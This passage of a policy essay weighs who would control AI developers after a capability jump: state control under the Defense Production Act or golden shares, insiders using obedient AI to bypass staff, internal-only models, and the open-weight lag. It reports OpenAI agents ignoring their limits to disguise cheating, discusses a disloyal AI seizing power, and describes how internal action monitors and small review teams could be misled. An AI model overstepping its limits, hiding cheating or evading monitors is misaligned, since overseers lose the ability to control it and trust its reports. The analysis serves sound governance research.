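The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave testing methods out of the law, but not to let a company choose its own auditor or keep the auditor's report within its board. Rules on choosing auditors and sharing their reports would not go out of date as models improved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that self-regulation can be effective but needs the government and others to take part. The nuclear industry's INPO worked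 on roughly those terms, backed by a regulator that could close a reactor.

The Accord's signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Kupor's suggestion that officials should verify audits and enforce compliance would be a first step toward that. If the Force recommends it in February, the companies will find it awkward to object to being legally required to do what they have already promised, although they could still strongly oppose the fines.

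## If capabilities jump again: state control, insider control or neither

A big enough advance in AI could make the Accord outdated before Congress turns any of it into law. People who expect such an advance disagree about who would control the developers afterwards. Some expect the government to take charge. Others think a few executives would be in control because they would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Still others think rivals would catch up so fast that controlling one company would matter little.

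### The case for a government takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared the politics of AI with those of the early covid pandemic. In late February 2020 few officials took the virus seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had committed more than 10% of GDP. He expected a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs, to have a similar effect.

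He thought developers might agree more or less voluntarily to merge and then work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the military would not necessarily employ the researchers. This would give the state control only if AI became decisive for national security and the government could compel a company that resisted and then direct its work.

Much of the security argument is about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, though outsiders cannot check this. It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, so a proposal already exists if political conditions become favorable.

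Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Politics has also not gone quite as Aschenbrenner expected. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). But three months earlier his administration had used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. Officials can intervene because a particular model scares them, even if they do not believe in superintelligence.

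*Against Aschenbrenner* objects instead that the forecast helps create the dangerous world it predicts. If American officials treat AI as a race for military dominance, other governments have more reason to join in. This is a good argument against recommending a government project, but such a race would make one more likely.

### What the government could compel

The broadest legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Biden's 2023 order used only its power to collect information. The Act also lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government could use these powers to monopolise the computing resources needed for frontier training. Nobody outside the government's project could then train a frontier model,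 even though the companies would still be private.

The Act lets the president control the supply of a material across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. A company that deliberately disobeys risks a fine of only $10,000, though the penalties also include up to a year in prison.

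The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not sell, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not supplied to anyone for two years. A developer could try to use the second exception to protect a model it has never released, but the department can tell it to accept the order anyway.

In February 2026 Dario Amodei said that Pentagon officials had threatened to invoke the Act to remove Anthropic's restrictions on military use, and to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to it. The Pentagon went ahead only with the designation. It may have doubted that a court would let it order a company to change its product, or it may have seen no need to use the Act because other developers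 had accepted its terms.

A developer that went to court could cite the steel case of 1952. President Truman seized the country's steel mills that April to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. However, no statute authorised that seizure, whereas a president using the Defense Production Act could cite that law.

As with the export controls, timing could matter more than the law. Unless a judge quickly suspended the order, the government could direct the company for months before losing in court, and during a rapid advance those months might matter most.

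The government may also get control by bargaining. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the think tank Convergence Analysis described a "soft nationalization", in which the state gradually acquires ways to influence AI companies without owning them outright. Two deals from 2025 suggest how this could happen. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for subsidies, most of which it had already promised. It also let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on the condition that the government receive a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

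A golden share in a frontier developer could give a government a veto over training, internal use or release. Officials would be most likely to get one when a company needed something from them, as California and Delaware secured conditions when OpenAI wanted to restructure. A negotiated share seems more likely than seizure to lead to lasting control, because the company would have agreed to it and would find it harder to challenge in court.

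### What the government could direct

Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, an official committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 (about $135,000 today) for his research. The full effort to build a bomb began more than two years after the warning.

Money would not give the government much of an advantage. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP a year at their peak. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* estimates the modern equivalent at about $100 billion a year, roughly what companies had already committed to Stargate, a data centre venture involving OpenAI.

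The government has people who can test AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But testing a finished model is easier than deciding whether to continue a training run when the safety tests are ambiguous, and Aschenbrenner expects a government project to face such decisions constantly.

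The people who know most about those decisions work for the developers. The Defense Production Act can bind their employers but cannot stop them from resigning. Aschenbrenner imagines moving a few hundred researchers to a secure site, with constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Many physicists accepted similar conditions during the Second World War because they feared a German bomb. Researchers who have just signed a letter asking for AI to slow down might not accept them for a project meant to win a race. Some foreign researchers might not get security clearance.

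The state can partly avoid this problem by relying on contractors, as it did in the 1940s, when the University of California ran Los Alamos and the chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford. But officials who depend on a contractor's knowledge tend to approve what it proposes, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. A government could probably set a developer's priorities and stop particular projects, but running the research day to day would be much harder.

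### Leaders who no longer need their staff

Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed other people to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need. A leader could replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Somebody could secretly build such loyalty into systems that other people trust. A small group could keep the best AI for planning and hacking to itself.

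The main concern is the takeover of a country. Taking control of an AI company from its board and staff would be a smaller step, but it would depend on similar conditions: AI can do the researchers' work, it obeys the people at the top, and nobody else finds out in time to intervene.

The best public measure of the first condition comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

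Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages, so the figure is not independent. A model could misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if important conversations were not recorded. Using records does avoid one weakness of the company's earlier evidence, which relied on surveys. METR warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of that kind.

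A simple calculation shows how automation could weaken a walkout. Suppose AI can do a share $a$ of a company's research with no human help, while the full staff could do all of it between them. If a fraction $f$ of the staff leave, the company can still do this share of its former work:

$$\min(1,\; a + 1 - f).$$

About 91% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023. With $a$ at zero, losing them would have cut research to 9% of its full speed. Research would continue at 59% with $a$ at 0.5, and at full speed with $a$ at 0.95. For Anthropic, the value of $a$ is the share of work at AL5, which was zero. Its 26% figure doesn't count because people still supervise that work.

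The calculation also wrongly treats all work as interchangeable. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into more than sixty tasks. If AI can do fifty of them, the people who do the others may become harder to replace. In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match or beat skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals. On that evidence, junior engineers would lose their bargaining power well before the senior researchers who decide what to work on do.

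Full automation of AI research could still happen quickly. Christiano wrote in September that it could take anywhere from several months to several years. METR criticised Anthropic's earlier analysis for overlooking the chance that AI speeds up research substantially before automating all of it. Leaders might therefore pull far ahead of rivals while still needing some of their staff.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AI systems would obey. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents ignored their limits to disguise their cheating. A reader replying to Davidson and his co-authors on LessWrong argued that insiders who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, which could let a disloyal system take power for itself and leave no human in control.

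Training models to refuse harmful requests may not protect against this either. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, designed to comply with any request. The public version might refuse to help the company's chief executive deceive the board, but the helpful-only version on his own computer would comply.

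Monitoring could make up for some of the lost human resistance. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before the agents took it. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at around 50 of the most serious. Those reviewers, and whoever sets the rules for the monitors, hold part of the power to refuse that once belonged to the engineers doing the work. They are a very small group compared with a workforce, so they would probably be easier to persuade, mislead or replace.

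### Models that stay inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies may have strong reasons to keep their best systems entirely in-house, especially to build even better ones. Customers, outside researchers and journalists could not then find the systems' faults as they do with released models, and would learn of them only if someone reported them or a system attacked another company.

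Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules would treat these models. They think the EU AI Act probably covers a system that a developer puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. On that reading, a model that writes a developer's commercial software would be covered.

The laws in California and New York explicitly address internal use, but they do not define important terms such as "extensively". They require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks, but not the underlying test data or an independent check. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but enforcement would start only when the company releases the model, and officials would have to know whom to ask.

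Internal models also change more often than the rules account for. A company can keep retraining a model and connecting it to other systems without a release that would trigger a review. Even voluntary reviews can fall behind. METR's assessment of Anthropic's risks from automated research, published in May, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

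*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends extending companies' danger thresholds to internal models, limiting who can use them, and having dedicated oversight teams. Kwon and Casper point to inspectors at nuclear plants and to drug trials, where companies must give regulators detailed plans before testing begins. These measures would help boards as well as governments.

Anthropic did volunteer the 26% figure, however, and evaluators and employees have revealed more. But most of this information still depends on developers permitting disclosure or employees being brave enough to speak out, and a leader planning to seize control would have good reason to withhold that permission and deter employees from speaking.

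### Rivals a few months behind

Officials or executives would gain little from controlling one developer if others could soon match it. In March 2026, four companies were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a company with a 25-point lead would win only about 54% of votes against the lower-rated rival.

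Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January they had trailed by an average of four months. Aschenbrenner had expected them to lag by a couple of years.

For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on an index that combines many tests, then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This definition of catching up is generous because an open model counts even if its estimated score is somewhat lower. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

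Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The lag in hacking ability matters most for security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on long ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch also reported that, even with this lag, GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

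Such a short lag weakens any government's power over AI. A state can order a company to withdraw a model from its servers, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews so far do not cover open models. It adds that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, so open models can also make potential victims less dependent on the leading developers.

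Organizations with similar models can still have very different amounts of power, though. A hospital can download a model but cannot afford to run 30,000 copies of it. The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, that could stop publishing their weights. Alibaba already offers some of its stronger models only through its own service. Open-weight models make OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions about what to train next less important, but they don't give anyone else a say in those decisions.

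The lag could also grow if the leading developer automates its research first. Let $L$ be the measured lag in months, $H$ the time the leader uses a model internally before release, and $s$ how many times faster the leader's research becomes than its followers'. After $t$ months at that speed, its lead in months of ordinary research is

$$L + H + (s-1)t.$$

If we add two months of internal use to Epoch's four months, and research runs three times as fast, the lead after half a year is $4+2+2\times 6=18$ months. All of these inputs except Epoch's figure are invented, and followers would speed up too once they had comparable AI. Christiano thinks the effect could be much larger. He writes that six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

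### Which premises can hold together

State control and insider control are compatible. Officials and executives could run a national project together, with few people outside it able to object. Automation, which strengthens the argument for insider control, would also weaken the best objection to state control, because a government that controlled AI capable of doing the research would no longer have to persuade reluctant researchers to stay.

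Secrecy can favor insider control over state control. A government is unlikely to take over a company because of a model it has never heard of, so insiders who hide an advance well enough can avoid the alarm that would bring officials in. But a leak or an escape could bring the government in very suddenly, and officials who had just discovered the secret might trust the company's leaders less than if they had known all along.

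The spread of capabilities conflicts with the other two arguments only if others keep catching up before a leader can use its lead. Four months is too short to build new weapons in the ordinary way, but it might be long enough to break into many computer systems, or to automate research and extend the lead. The United States could also control its own developers without controlling the technology, if comparable models spread from China.

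Future events should make it easier to choose between these arguments. If a developer obeyed the government against its own wishes, either because the government had obtained a permanent veto over its training or because a court had upheld an order under the Defense Production Act, that would be strong evidence for state control. Another voluntary agreement would not be strong evidence. If a chief executive defied most of the research staff and the research continued at much the same pace, that would be evidence for insider control. The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI involved too few people to test this.

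The argument that control will spread would be stronger if open models kept matching closed ones on private tests within months of the closed models' first internal use, even as the leading developers automated more of their work. If the lag grew as automation increased, it would matter more who controlled the leading developer. Anthropic plans to update its automation figures regularly and Epoch has measured the lag several times, so it may be possible to compare the two well before a court or a staff revolt settles who has control.
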